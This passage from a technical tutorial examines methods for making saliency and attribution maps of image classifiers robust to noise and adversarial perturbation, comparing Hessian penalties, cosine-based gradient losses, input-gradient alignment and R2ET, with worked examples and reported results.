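Robust attribution regularisation did far better, but its network reached only 49.5% accuracy on the training images, against 81.2% for SSR and 82.9% for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues found its training slow to converge and sensitive to the initial weights, and reported the best of several attempts. A network that has barely learned the task can easily have steady maps, so this row is weak evidence of how the method compares at equal accuracy.

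They also conclude that SSR is comparable to adversarial training and sometimes better. But the adversarial training in that comparison used very small perturbations. Their Euclidean length was at most 0.25 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is about 0.005 levels per colour value if spread evenly. The researchers acknowledge in the supplement that adversarial training protected attributions much better when they changed the pixel scale to 0 to 1, where the same number means a perturbation 255 times as large.

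In a separate ImageNet test in the supplement, Wang and colleagues attacked a pre-trained ResNet-50 that had gone through stronger adversarial training, with a limit of 8 levels. Averaged over the same attack sizes, the top-k attack left 74% of the 1,000 highest-ranked features in place, compared with 24% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. They did not train an ImageNet network with SSR.

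## Why a small Hessian can leave an attribution fragile

A Hessian penalty limits the distance between the gradients at two nearby inputs, but people comparing saliency maps see only the gradients' directions. Shortening both gradients reduces the distance without changing their directions. In a 2022 paper that appeared at AAAI 2023, Joo and colleagues argued that a network can therefore have a small Hessian and saliency maps as fragile as before.

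### Rescaling the last layer

Suppose a logit has the gradient (1, 0) at an image x and (0, 1) at a nearby image x′. Multiplying the weights and biases of the network's last layer by 0.01 scales every logit and all its derivatives by 0.01 at every input.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at x | (1, 0) | (0.01, 0) |
| Gradient at x′ | (0, 1) | (0, 0.01) |
| Distance between the gradients | 1.41 | 0.014 |
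| Hessian norm | h | h/100 |
| Hessian penalty (squared norm) | h² | h²/10,000 |
| Angle between the gradients | 90° | 90° |
| Maps scaled to sum to 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

The predicted classes don't change either, because the largest logit is still the largest. The penalty has fallen by a factor of 10,000, but a user would see exactly the same maps. The same is true of gradient times input and integrated gradients, because both scale with the gradient.

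Joo and colleagues call a measure normalisation-invariant if it gives the same value for any two networks whose gradients point the same way at every input. The distance ‖∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x)‖ is not normalisation-invariant, because multiplying g by a positive number α multiplies the distance by α. Any network that ends in a fully connected layer allows this rescaling, including one with Softplus activations. A ReLU network without biases allows it in every layer, because relu(αz) = α·relu(z).

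The cosine of the angle between two attribution maps does not depend on their scale. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses cosine similarity partly because it can stand in for Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of features in two maps but has no useful derivative. Other evaluations remove the scale before measuring. *FRInGe* (2026), for example, divides each map by its length so that its sensitivity score reflects a change in the map's structure.

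### The ratio that limits the angle

Let a be the gradient at x, b the gradient at x + δ, and θ the angle between them. The shortest distance from the tip of a to the line through b is ‖a‖ sin θ. Since b itself lies on that line, the distance from a to b is at least as large:

‖a‖ sin θ ≤ ‖a − b‖.

The same argument works with a and b exchanged, so for angles up to 90 degrees, the sine of the angle is at most the length of the difference between the gradients divided by the length of either gradient. Larger angles can't occur if the difference is shorter than the longer gradient, because the distance between two vectors at 90 degrees or more is at least the length of the longer one.

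For a short step of length ε, the difference is at most about ε‖H‖₂, so

sin θ ≲ ε‖H‖₂ / ‖∇g(x)‖.

Rescaling the network multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same number, so the fraction doesn't change. With a step of 0.1, a Hessian norm of 2 and a gradient of length 1, the angle is at most about 12 degrees. With the same step and Hessian but a gradient of length 0.25, the limit rises to 53 degrees.

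A small ratio is enough to keep the gradient's direction steady over a short step, but it isn't necessary, because only the part of Hδ perpendicular to the gradient can turn the gradient. For the single unit q(w·x) from earlier, Hδ is always a multiple of w, so the ratio can be as large as you like while the normalised map stays fixed. A penalty on the ratio would discourage this harmless change too.

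Joo and colleagues reach the same ratio by way of the cosine distance Γ = ½(1 − cos θ), which is 0 for gradients in the same direction, ½ for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. Their theorem holds for a twice-differentiable function g and a small step δ of length ε:

Γ ≤ (ε‖H(x)‖_F + O(ε²)) / ‖∇g(x + δ)‖,

where O(ε²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as ε². This bound is looser than the one from the sine. If the ratio is 0.1 and we ignore the extra terms, the theorem allows Γ = 0.1, which is an angle of 37 degrees, while the sine bound allows less than 6. The reason is that Γ is about θ²/4 for small angles, so it should shrink with the square of the ratio.

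They also compared a slightly tighter version of the bound with the measured cosine distance, using a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and report that the two aligned well. This supports the ratio as a guide to the angle in smooth networks. But they trained those networks with terms that compare gradients at nearby points, so the comparison doesn't show how a Hessian penalty affects the gradient's length.

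### A trained network with a small Hessian and a large angle

The rescaled network above was built by hand. To show that training can produce something similar, Joo and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a synthetic two-class dataset and compared the logit's gradients at two nearby points close to the decision boundary.

With ReLU and ordinary training, the gradient's direction changed sharply between the points. With Softplus, the gradients were closer together and better aligned. A third network combined Softplus with maximum-entropy regularisation, a training term that rewards spreading the probability over the classes. Its gradients were also close together, but mainly because they had become shorter, and the cosine similarity between them was very low.

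This example shows that a trained network can have a small input Hessian and still have a fragile attribution. It is weaker evidence against Hessian penalties than it may seem, because none of these networks was trained with one. Maximum-entropy regularisation directly favours small differences between logits, which make the probabilities more even, so short gradients are expected. Whether a Hessian penalty would produce such a network depends on the other terms in the loss.

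### How much shrinking cross-entropy allows

Cross-entropy penalizes drastic shrinking of the logits. If a ten-class network's logit for the correct class is 8 above each of the others, the network gives that class a probability of 99.7% and has a loss of 0.003. Multiplying the logits by 0.01 reduces the lead to 0.08 and the probability to 11%, and raises the loss to 2.23, almost the 2.30 of a network that gives every class the same probability.

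Milder shrinking raises the loss much less. Multiplying the logits by 0.7 halves the penalty and raises the loss only to 0.033. In the 2020 CIFAR-10 experiments of Dombrowski and colleagues, a Softplus network with β = 10, trained without weight decay or a penalty, had a Hessian norm of about 504. At a penalty strength of ζ = 1e-6, that norm would add about 0.25 to the loss for each image. If rescaling were the only way to lower the total, the best factor for the ten-class example would be about two thirds. With ζ = 1e-5, it would be about 0.4, which would lower the probability of the correct class to 73%. Neither rescaling would change the angles between gradients.

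So training can reduce the penalty partly by rescaling, and more so when the penalty is weighted more heavily. But rescaling can't have been the main effect in the 2020 experiments, because rescaling alone would have left that network's Pearson correlation between clean and noisy maps at 0.34, and the penalty with ζ = 1e-6 raised it to 0.73.

The gradient may still have become shorter at the same time. The average weight norm fell by a quarter, and the network has six layers. If every layer's weights shrank by a quarter, the gradient of a ReLU network without biases would shrink by a factor of about 5.6, and a Softplus network could behave similarly.

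In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the norms of the loss gradient and its Hessian in an ordinarily trained network and in two that they had made robust, one through adversarial training and one through the gradient-norm penalty. In the robust networks, the gradient norm was smaller by around two orders of magnitude, the spectral norm of the Hessian by more than six, and the average ratio of Hessian norm to gradient norm by more than three.

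Both training methods are designed to shorten the gradient, yet the Hessian shrank far more. This is encouraging because it shows that a network can have both short gradients and a low ratio of Hessian to gradient. But these networks were trained without a Hessian penalty, and the measurements were of the loss, where softmax adds its own curvature, so we can't tell from them what happens to the gradient of a logit.

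### Rescaling works differently for log-probabilities

The scale argument needs a correction when the attribution explains a log-probability. Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, all the curvature of the log-probability comes from the softmax. Multiplying the logits by α multiplies the Hessian by α² but the gradient only by α, apart from the effect of changes in the class probabilities. When α is small, the probabilities are almost equal and barely change as α shrinks further, so the ratio of the Hessian to the gradient falls in proportion to α.

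The earlier picture, with 98% for dog, 1.5% for wolf and 0.5% for cat, can serve as an example. Suppose the dog gradient differs from the wolf and cat gradients by two perpendicular vectors, each of length 1.

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of dog | Gradient norm | Hessian spectral norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.039 | 0.0028 | 0.071 |
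| 0.01 | 34% | 0.0046 | 0.000033 | 0.0071 |

In the second row the gradient is longer than before, although the logits are ten times smaller. This is because wolf and cat now have more than half of the probability, so the comparisons with them get more weight. Within the region, shrinking the logits does steady the direction of the map, but it also makes the network much less sure of its predictions.

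Rescaling the logits doesn't help with the kinks. In a two-class classifier with logits g(x) and 0, where g is the two-unit ReLU network from earlier, the gradient of the first class's log-probability is (1 − p)∇g. This always points the same way as ∇g, so it still turns by 90 degrees between (0, −t) and (0, t), whatever number multiplies the logits. With Softplus in place of ReLU, the bends add their own part to the Hessian. Once the probabilities are almost equal, shrinking the logits further reduces this part only as fast as the gradient, so its contribution to the ratio of the Hessian to the gradient remains.

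Mehrpanah and colleagues (2026), who compute attributions for log-probabilities, still describe the input Hessian as a direct measure of attribution robustness. Their proposition compares the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at two learning rates without dividing by the length of the gradient. A larger learning rate could shrink the Hessian and the gradient together, in which case the proposition would hold but the normalised map would be no more robust. Their experiments avoid this problem because the sensitivity score scales every map to length 1.

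### The Hessian describes only a small neighbourhood

The second derivative at one point can also badly underestimate how much the slope changes over a longer step, as it did for the Softplus unit with β = 100 in the previous section. Dividing by the gradient norm doesn't fix this.

Two such units can turn the gradient as well. In the two-unit network with β = 100, consider the points (0, −0.141) and (0, 0.141), where each unit receives an input of 0.1 or −0.1. At the first point the gradient has length 1 to within 0.01%, and the Hessian is 0.0045 times the identity matrix. The points are 0.283 apart, so the ratio is

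0.283 × 0.0045 / 1 ≈ 0.0013,

which predicts a turn of at most 0.07 degrees. The gradient actually turns by 89.99 degrees. Both the Hessian and its ratio to the gradient were small at the starting point, and neither gave any warning.

The parameter β determines how far the input can move before such a prediction becomes inaccurate. Away from the bend, the second derivative of Softplus is about βe^(−β|z|), so it changes by a factor of about 2.7 whenever the unit's input z moves by 1/β. A move of 0.2 is twenty times that distance when β = 100, but only a fifth of it when β = 1, where the prediction would be reasonable.

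This restriction can be easy to miss in the formulas. Joo and colleagues restate the path bound of Dombrowski and colleagues with the Hessian at x alone, whereas the original uses the largest Hessian norm anywhere. Joo and colleagues' own theorem is correct for small steps, but in the example just given nearly all of the change would be in the O(ε²) term. A penalty that lowers the ratio at the training images would have the same limitation as one that lowers the Hessian there.

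In the 2020 experiments, the ReLU network and the Softplus network with β = 10 had about equally unsteady attribution maps when trained with a weight decay of 5e-3 and no penalty. At the 2.5% noise level, the Pearson correlation was 0.62 for the ReLU network and 0.64 for the Softplus network. Yet the Hessian of the ReLU network's logits is zero at practically every image, while the Softplus network's average Hessian norm was 9.54.

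### Networks with nearly equal Hessian norms

The same experiments include networks that were trained by different methods but have almost the same Hessian norm. All the networks below use Softplus, and the correlation is again between plain-gradient maps at the 2.5% noise level.

| Weight decay | β | Penalty strength ζ | Accuracy | Average weight norm | Hessian norm | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
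| 0 | 10 | 1e-5 | 85.56% | 20.59 | 8.49 | 0.84 |
| 5e-3 | 10 | 0 | 86.13% | 4.81 | 9.54 | 0.64 |
| 5e-3 | 5 | 0 | 85.44% | 4.76 | 7.49 | 0.64 |
| 5e-3 | 10 | 1e-5 | 85.59% | 4.66 | 3.73 | 0.72 |
| 5e-3 | 10 | 1e-3 | 83.11% | 4.30 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The network trained with the penalty alone has a Hessian norm of 8.49 and a correlation of 0.84. Strong weight decay alone gives a similar norm, 9.54, but a correlation of only 0.64. The network with β = 5 also reaches only 0.64, even though its Hessian is smaller than the penalised network's, so the small difference in norms doesn't explain the gap in correlation. When Dombrowski and colleagues combined strong weight decay with a penalty, the correlation reached 0.84 only once the Hessian norm was down to 0.86, about a tenth of the norm with the penalty alone.

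The scale argument predicts this result if weight decay shrinks the gradient as well as the Hessian. That is plausible because the weights are much smaller, but it is unproven because the paper doesn't report gradient norms. If the ratio alone determined the correlation, the gradient norm in the last row would have to be about a tenth of that in the first. Anyone with the trained networks could check this in a few minutes.

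Curvature between the images may also explain part of the gap. At 0.5% noise, the correlation was 0.98 for the network with the penalty alone and 0.91 for the β = 10 network with weight decay alone. If the change in the β = 10 network's gradient were uncorrelated with the original map and grew in proportion to the noise, as a constant Hessian implies, the correlation would fall to about 0.74 at 1% noise and 0.40 at 2.5%. The measured values were higher, at 0.82 and 0.64.

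The maps therefore changed more slowly with distance than a constant Hessian would imply. One would expect this if the noise carried each image across many separate bends whose effects partly cancel. It could also happen if a minority of images had very unsteady maps that pulled the average down even at the lowest noise level. Either way, the average Hessian norm at the images is not enough to predict how steady the maps will be, and gradient norms would supply only part of the missing information.

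## Training nearby gradients to keep their direction and ranking

A Hessian penalty measures curvature only at the training images, and training can lower the penalty by shortening the gradient. A training term can avoid both problems by comparing the directions of the gradients at two points some distance apart. Joo and colleagues added such a term to their training loss in 2022, along with a second term that still depends on the gradient's length.

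### The loss, step by step

Let a = ∇g_y(x) be the gradient of the correct class's logit at a training image x, and b = ∇g_y(x + δ) the same gradient at a random neighbour. The loss for the image is

L(x) + λ_cos · ½(1 − a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖)) + λ_ℓ2 · ‖b − a‖.

The cosine term is normalisation-invariant. The other one, which they call the ℓ2 term because it is a Euclidean distance, is not. A training step runs as follows:

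1. A forward pass gives the ordinary loss L(x), and a backward pass to the pixels gives a. From here on, the program treats a as a constant.
2. The program draws δ, with each entry uniform between −ε and ε.
3. A forward and a backward pass at x + δ give b, and the software records both passes.
4. The program computes the two terms from a and b, multiplies them by their penalty strengths and adds them to L(x).
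5. A last backward pass differentiates the total with respect to the weights.

The program draws one neighbour for each image at each training step. A single draw is noisy, but the program revisits each image many times during training and draws a new neighbour each time.

Treating the gradient a as a constant made training about 25% faster and had no significant effect on accuracy or robustness. The lack of a significant effect is to be expected because both penalty terms are symmetric in a and b, and x + δ is almost as typical an input as x. The two gradients should therefore contribute about equally to the weight update, so dropping one contribution is much like halving both penalty strengths.

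The loss can also train a ReLU network, where a Hessian penalty on the logits has no effect. As with the gradient-norm penalty, this works because the input gradient still depends on the weights. In the two-unit network from earlier, with x at (0, −t) and its neighbour at (0, t), a = w₂, b = w₁ and the cosine term is ½. Its derivative with respect to w₁ is −½w₂, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.4 and λ_cos = 1 changes w₁ to w₁ + 0.2w₂, which reduces the angle between the two gradients from 90 to about 79 degrees.

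The calculation treats the pattern of active units as constant, so these terms don't directly push a kink away from the image, whereas a Hessian penalty on a Softplus network can. They fall when the slopes on the two sides of the kink become more alike or, for the ℓ2 term, when both slopes shrink. This is only an argument about ReLU networks, and the results of Joo and colleagues don't test it, because every network in their main comparison used Softplus with β = 3.

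### Why the ℓ2 term stays

Joo and colleagues keep the ℓ2 term, even though it depends on scale, because the cosine term ignores how fast the gradient's length changes. Suppose that the gradient at distance s along a line from the image is (1 − s/r)w, and that training samples neighbours only up to distance r. Every sampled gradient points the same way, so the cosine term is zero. But at s = 0.9r the gradient has shrunk to a tenth of its original length, and at s = 1.1r it points the opposite way. The ℓ2 term equals (s/r)‖w‖, so it penalizes the shrinkage before the gradient reverses.

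They also expected training to be unstable with the cosine term alone. The term's derivative with respect to b has length sin θ/(2‖b‖), where θ is the angle between a and b. At the same angle, a gradient of length 0.01 therefore produces a signal 100 times as strong as a gradient of length 1. The ℓ2 term doesn't fully solve this, because it also rewards shorter gradients. Joo and colleagues found that with a very large λ_cos, the maps could collapse to the edges in the image.

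### Results under noise and under attack

The 2022 tests on ResNet-18 used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The noise score is the average cosine similarity between an image's plain-gradient maps before and after adding uniform noise of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel. The insertion scores use the pixel-restoring test described at the start, averaging the probability of the true class as pixels return in order of attribution. The attacked score takes that order from an image that an attacker has changed by at most 2 levels per pixel, over 100 steps, to make its map resemble a picture frame.

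| Data | Training | Accuracy | Similarity under noise | Insertion, clean | Insertion, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 94.0% | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian penalty | 93.3% | 0.864 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 term only | 93.3% | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | both terms | 93.0% | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | ordinary | 79.0% | 0.790 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
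| ImageNet-100 | Hessian penalty | 78.9% | 0.830 | 42.4 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ2 term only | 78.0% | 0.913 | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | both terms | 78.0% | 0.942 | 45.2 | 37.0 |

A cosine similarity of 0.724 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees, and 0.931 to about 21 degrees. The full loss roughly halved the angle on both datasets and lowered accuracy by one point.

The ℓ2 term accounted for most of the advantage over the Hessian penalty under noise, about two thirds on CIFAR-10 and three quarters on ImageNet-100. This is a little awkward for the theory, because Joo and colleagues had proved that the term is not normalisation-invariant. For a tiny δ, it is close to a Hessian penalty because b − a ≈ Hδ, but it compares points a finite distance apart and doesn't square the distance between their gradients. The finite distance probably explains the ℓ2 term's advantage, because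 it captures curvature that the Hessian at x misses, but only runs with several values of ε could confirm this.

The cosine term matters more under attack. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 term raised the attacked score by 5.0 points over the Hessian penalty, and adding the cosine term raised it by another 5.6. On ImageNet-100, the gains were 1.8 and 1.6 points.

I would give the attacked scores more weight than the noise scores, because the noise test favours the full loss in two ways. The cosine term optimises almost exactly what the test measures, which is cosine similarity under uniform noise. Joo and colleagues also chose the penalty strengths that gave the highest noise score while losing at most one point of accuracy, and the full loss has two strengths to tune while the competing methods have one.

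On ImageNet-100, most of the improvement in the attacked insertion score was already present on clean images. Training with both terms raised the attacked score by 7.2 points and the clean score by 5.4. The attack still lowered the score by 8.2 points, compared with 10.0 after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the drop was halved, from 9.1 to 4.5 points. The ImageNet-100 network trained with both terms had the steadiest maps in the table under noise, yet the attack damaged them nearly as much as the ordinary network's maps.

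The results for gradient times input follow the same pattern. For methods that modify the backward pass, the cosine term made little difference on CIFAR-10. Joo and colleagues report a noise similarity for guided backpropagation of 0.976 with the ℓ2 term alone and 0.974 with both terms, and an attacked score of 65.1 in both cases. On ImageNet-100, the cosine term helped, raising the attacked score from 40.9 to 42.5.

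### Constraining the layers or the predictions

The cosine term applies only at the neighbours sampled during training. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022) instead constrain the network's layers to lower the ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient norm. A lower ratio limits how much the gradient can change direction over a short step.

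A chain with one unit per layer shows why this can work. If u is the inner function and f the outer one, the first derivative of f(u(x)) is f′u′ and the second is f″u′² + f′u″. Dividing the second by the first gives

(f″/f′)·u′ + u″/u′.

The ratio for the whole chain is therefore a sum of the layers' ratios, each multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. A linear layer has a ratio of zero. For Softplus the ratio is β times (1 − its slope), which never exceeds β. Small slopes and a small β keep the ratio small at every input, even those far from the training images, so the method trains β along with the weights and limits how much the linear and normalisation layers can stretch their inputs.

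The guarantee fails with several units per layer because their gradients can cancel. For example, softplus(x) + softplus(−x) has a slope of 0 and a second derivative of β/2 at x = 0, so the ratio grows without limit near that point and the gradient reverses there. Every smooth function with a peak or trough has such a point. Constraining the layers can reduce the curvature around it but cannot stop the gradient from changing direction across it.

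Adversarial training on explanations (ATEX), from *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* by Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), constrains the network's predictions, so it needs no second derivatives. Joo and colleagues describe it as a form of knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher's geometry determines which inputs the method samples. Matching outputs at neighbouring points fixes the average slope between them, but the gradient at each point can still change direction. The method also doesn't favour gradients with a stable direction over gradients with a small magnitude.

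In the 2022 comparison, which used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ATEX raised accuracy from 86.8% to 88.0% but barely affected the maps. Noise similarity rose from 0.760 to 0.771, and the attacked insertion score fell from 29.1 to 28.9. The two-term loss gave scores of 0.895 and 35.8, with an accuracy of 86.1%.

### Aligning the gradient with the image

The image itself can also serve as a reference for the gradient. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, start from the observation that the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks tend to resemble the input image. If the gradient at each of two nearby points is close to the image at that point, the two gradients must be close to each other. By the triangle inequality,

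max ‖∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x)‖ ≤ 2 · max ‖∇g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε,

where both maxima run over perturbations of length at most ε.

The argument works for any reference picture that changes slowly with the input, not only the image itself. A picture that never changes would give a tighter bound, without the ε. The bound is also weak unless each gradient is almost perfectly aligned with its image. If both gradients are 60 degrees from their images, they can still be about 120 degrees apart. To guarantee a turn of under 30 degrees, each gradient would have to lie within about 15 degrees of its image. The case for the method therefore depends more on its results than on the bound.

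The training term is a triplet loss, which compares an anchor with one vector that should be close to it and another that should be far away. The anchor is the image. Let c_y be the cosine between the image and the gradient of the correct class's logit, and c_r the cosine for the highest-scoring wrong class. The term is

log(1 + exp(c_r − c_y)).

It equals 0.69 when the cosines are equal and 0.37 when c_y = 0.5 and c_r = −0.3. It reaches its minimum of 0.13 only when the first gradient points in the same direction as the image and the second points in the opposite direction. Multiplying the logits by a positive number doesn't change it, so the network can't reduce it by rescaling them.

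For every batch, the method first takes three steps of projected gradient descent to find the perturbation that most increases the triplet term, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. It then updates the network to lower both the cross-entropy and the triplet term at the perturbed image. It computes the triplet term with Softplus (β = 50) in place of ReLU, but keeps ReLU for the cross-entropy.

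Singh and colleagues attacked integrated-gradients maps on 1,000 test images per dataset, using Ghorbani and colleagues' attack with the same limit of 8 levels. The table gives the share of top-ranked features that remained top-ranked after the attack, along with ordinary test accuracy. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs.

| Dataset | Overlap, ordinary | Overlap, adversarial | Overlap, image-aligned | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, image-aligned |
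|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 69% | 93% | 95.3% | 87.3% | 89.8% |
| SVHN | 60% | 40% | 61% | 95.7% | 92.8% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | 69% | 86% | 92% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Flower | 38% | 81% | 80% | 93.9% | 92.6% | 93.2% |

The benefit varied a lot across datasets. Alignment beat adversarial training by 24 points on CIFAR-10 but did not beat it on Flower. On SVHN it hardly improved the overlap, although the rank correlation of the whole map rose from 0.57 to 0.73. The plain gradient is a harder test than integrated gradients with a black baseline, which multiplies gradients by the image and so may help to steady the ranking. With the plain gradient, the overlap on CIFAR-10 rose from 14% to 76%.

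Joo and colleagues later tested this method, which they call input gradient alignment. Under noise, its similarity was 0.837, lower than the Hessian penalty's 0.872. The attack reduced its insertion score on the small CIFAR-10 network from 37.9 to 34.0, a smaller drop than the two-term loss's fall from 43.3 to 35.8. This is probably because Singh and colleagues train on the worst neighbour they can find, while Joo and colleagues train on a random one.

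A gradient map that resembles the image is not necessarily more informative about the model. It is as accurate as any other gradient map, in the sense that it still shows the network's true sensitivity. But at the minimum of the triplet term, the map for the correct class would be the photograph and the map for its closest rival would be the photograph's negative, so neither would show which features separate the two classes. Trained networks are presumably far from this limit, but the triplet term pushes them towards it.

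Another explanation for the robustness is that raising the cosine between image and gradient increases how far the image must move before the logit drops to zero. In a ReLU network without biases, x·∇g(x) = g(x), so the cosine is g(x)/(‖x‖‖∇g(x)‖). Raising it therefore raises g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖, which estimates that distance, and the gradient's resemblance to the image may be a by-product. Consistent with this, the aligned CIFAR-10 network kept 37.6% accuracy under an attack on its predictions, compared with 0% for the ordinary network and 44.1% for the adversarially trained one.

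Singh and colleagues also tested whether the maps could locate birds in photographs. They drew a box around each map's high-scoring area and counted it as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. For plain-gradient maps of a ResNet-50, the success rate was 50.2% after ordinary training, 66.7% after adversarial training and 82.7% after alignment. The improvement is large, but a map that copied the bird's outline would also score well, even if the network relied on something else.

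Class activation maps offer a partial check because they come from the network's last feature maps, not its input gradient. If the aligned network had learned to use more of the bird, these maps would probably locate it better too. They did slightly worse on the ResNet-50, at 58.9% against 60.4% for the ordinary network, but improved from 48.8% to 52.9% on a VGG network. So the gain seems specific to the gradient that the method trained, at least on the ResNet-50.

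### Widening the gaps between features

Software often shows users only the highest-ranked features. If two scores are nearly tied, a tiny change in the gradient's direction can change which features appear. In the example below, the software shows only the top feature of three.

| Case | Scores at x | Scores at x + δ | Angle between maps | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | (0.50, 0.48, 0.10) | (0.48, 0.50, 0.10) | 2° | changes from 1 to 2 |
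| Wide gap | (0.70, 0.28, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.38, 0.10) | 10° | stays 1 |

The second map rotates more than four times as far as the first, so a cosine term would penalise that change more, even though only the first change alters the answer the user gets.

*Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) therefore trains the gaps directly. Its attribution I is the gradient of the predicted class's probability. For a top-k feature i and a lower-ranked feature j, the gap is Iᵢ − Iⱼ. The paper defines ranking thickness as this gap averaged along the straight line from x to a perturbed input, over perturbations, and over all such pairs.

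The gap changes at a rate of at most ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖, where Hᵢ is the i-th row of the Hessian. No perturbation shorter than

(Iᵢ − Iⱼ) / max ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

can therefore swap the two features, provided the maximum covers every input within reach. If that maximum is 0.2, the near-tie in the table is safe only up to a distance of 0.1, and the wide gap up to 2.1.

This quotient is normalisation-invariant, which would make it an attractive training target. But the 2022 preprint of the work, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, reports that training on such a ratio hardly converged. The actual method, R2ET (robust ranking explanation via thickness), uses a sum instead:

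L − λ₁ · Σᵢ Σⱼ (Iᵢ − Iⱼ) + λ₂‖H‖,

where i runs over the top k features and j over the rest. With three features and k = 1, the double sum is 2I₁ − I₂ − I₃. The ranking comes from the network itself, as it stood at the previous training step.

The sum loses some of the quotient's advantages. Lengthening the gradient widens every gap without making any swap harder relative to the Hessian, so the λ₁ term favors larger gradients while the λ₂ term favors smaller ones. The sum also doesn't single out near-ties. Scores of (0.60, 0.58, 0.02) earn a larger total than (0.50, 0.48, 0.10), although features 1 and 2 are just as close. A variant called R2ET-mm addresses this by comparing only k pairs near the cut-off. Because training widens existing gaps, it may also entrench an early ranking that had little justification.

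Chen and colleagues tested these methods with an attack that reduces the sum of the gaps. The table gives the percentage of top features that remained at the top after the attack, counting the top 8 features on the tabular datasets (Adult, Bank and COMPAS) and the top 50 on the others. ADHD and BP are graph datasets. The Hessian baseline is again the finite difference along the sign of the gradient.

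| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| Estimated Hessian | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Exact Hessian | 89.6 | 81.9 | 77.2 | – | – | – | – |
| R2ET, gap term only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
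| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| R2ET-mm | 87.8 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 78.0 | 58.8 | 73.8 |

The evidence for using gaps is strongest on ADHD, where R2ET kept 71.6% of the top features and the Hessian penalty kept 58.2%. The evidence is weak on the two image datasets. R2ET beat the Hessian penalty by half a percentage point on MNIST but trailed it by two points on CIFAR-10, where R2ET-mm beat the Hessian penalty by one point. The Hessian penalty kept the highest percentage of top features on BP, but its network was also about 4% worse at prediction than the others.

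On the tabular data, switching to Softplus did very well and was the best method on COMPAS. Hessian penalties often did worse there than ordinary training, and on Bank, adding the Hessian term to R2ET cut its score from 100.0 to 80.4. A penalty that shrinks the gaps as fast as the Hessian would not help rankings, and one that shrinks them faster would harm them. That may be what happened, although the paper's only explanation is that the gap term alone gave greater thickness. The percentages on tabular data would also be high by chance. COMPAS has 16 features, so two random lists of 8 would share half their entries on average.

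For individual records in the COMPAS network trained with R2ET, the number of attack steps before the first swap in the feature ranking correlated at 0.89 with the record's thickness but only 0.06 with its Hessian norm. Thickness measures how well the ranking holds near the record, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. The low correlation with the Hessian norm is more informative because it suggests that curvature alone is a poor predictor of which rankings will change under attack.

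Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. On the ordinary ADHD network, an attack that maximises the Euclidean distance between maps left 81.1% of the top features in place, while the ranking attack left 45.5%. The frame-shaped attack that Joo and colleagues used also relies on Euclidean distance, so their networks might be less robust to an attack on the top features than their scores suggest. The R2ET comparison doesn't include their loss.

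Training a network to keep one attribution's ranking stable may make its ranking under another attribution less stable than an ordinary network's. Chen and colleagues also computed other attributions on the same networks. With integrated gradients on Adult, the ordinary network kept 71.8% of its top features, while R2ET kept 54.0% and its best variant 57.3%. On MNIST the robustness did carry over, with R2ET keeping 90.4% and the ordinary network 82.8%. Chen and colleagues concluded that R2ET and its variants consistently kept the most top features, but the Adult results contradict this.

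## Setting the penalty strength: accuracy, time and memory

Copying the strength of these penalties from a paper rarely works because the right value depends on the units of the input. When pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the squared Hessian norm of the same network is about four billion times smaller, so ζ would have to be about four billion times larger to have the same effect. The practical way to choose a strength is to train several networks at different strengths and compare them.

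### A procedure for choosing the strength

In 2022, Joo and colleagues searched a grid of strengths and trained three networks from scratch at each setting. Among the settings that lost at most one percentage point of accuracy, they took the one whose plain-gradient maps were steadiest under noise. A fuller version of their rule looks like this:

1. Tune the learning rate and weight decay of the ordinary network, then train it with several random seeds. Its mean accuracy minus the loss you are willing to accept is the accuracy floor.
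2. Measure the penalty term on the ordinary network. Start at the strength where the term would add about 0.001 to the loss.
3. Train one network at that strength, multiply the strength by ten, and repeat until accuracy falls below the floor.
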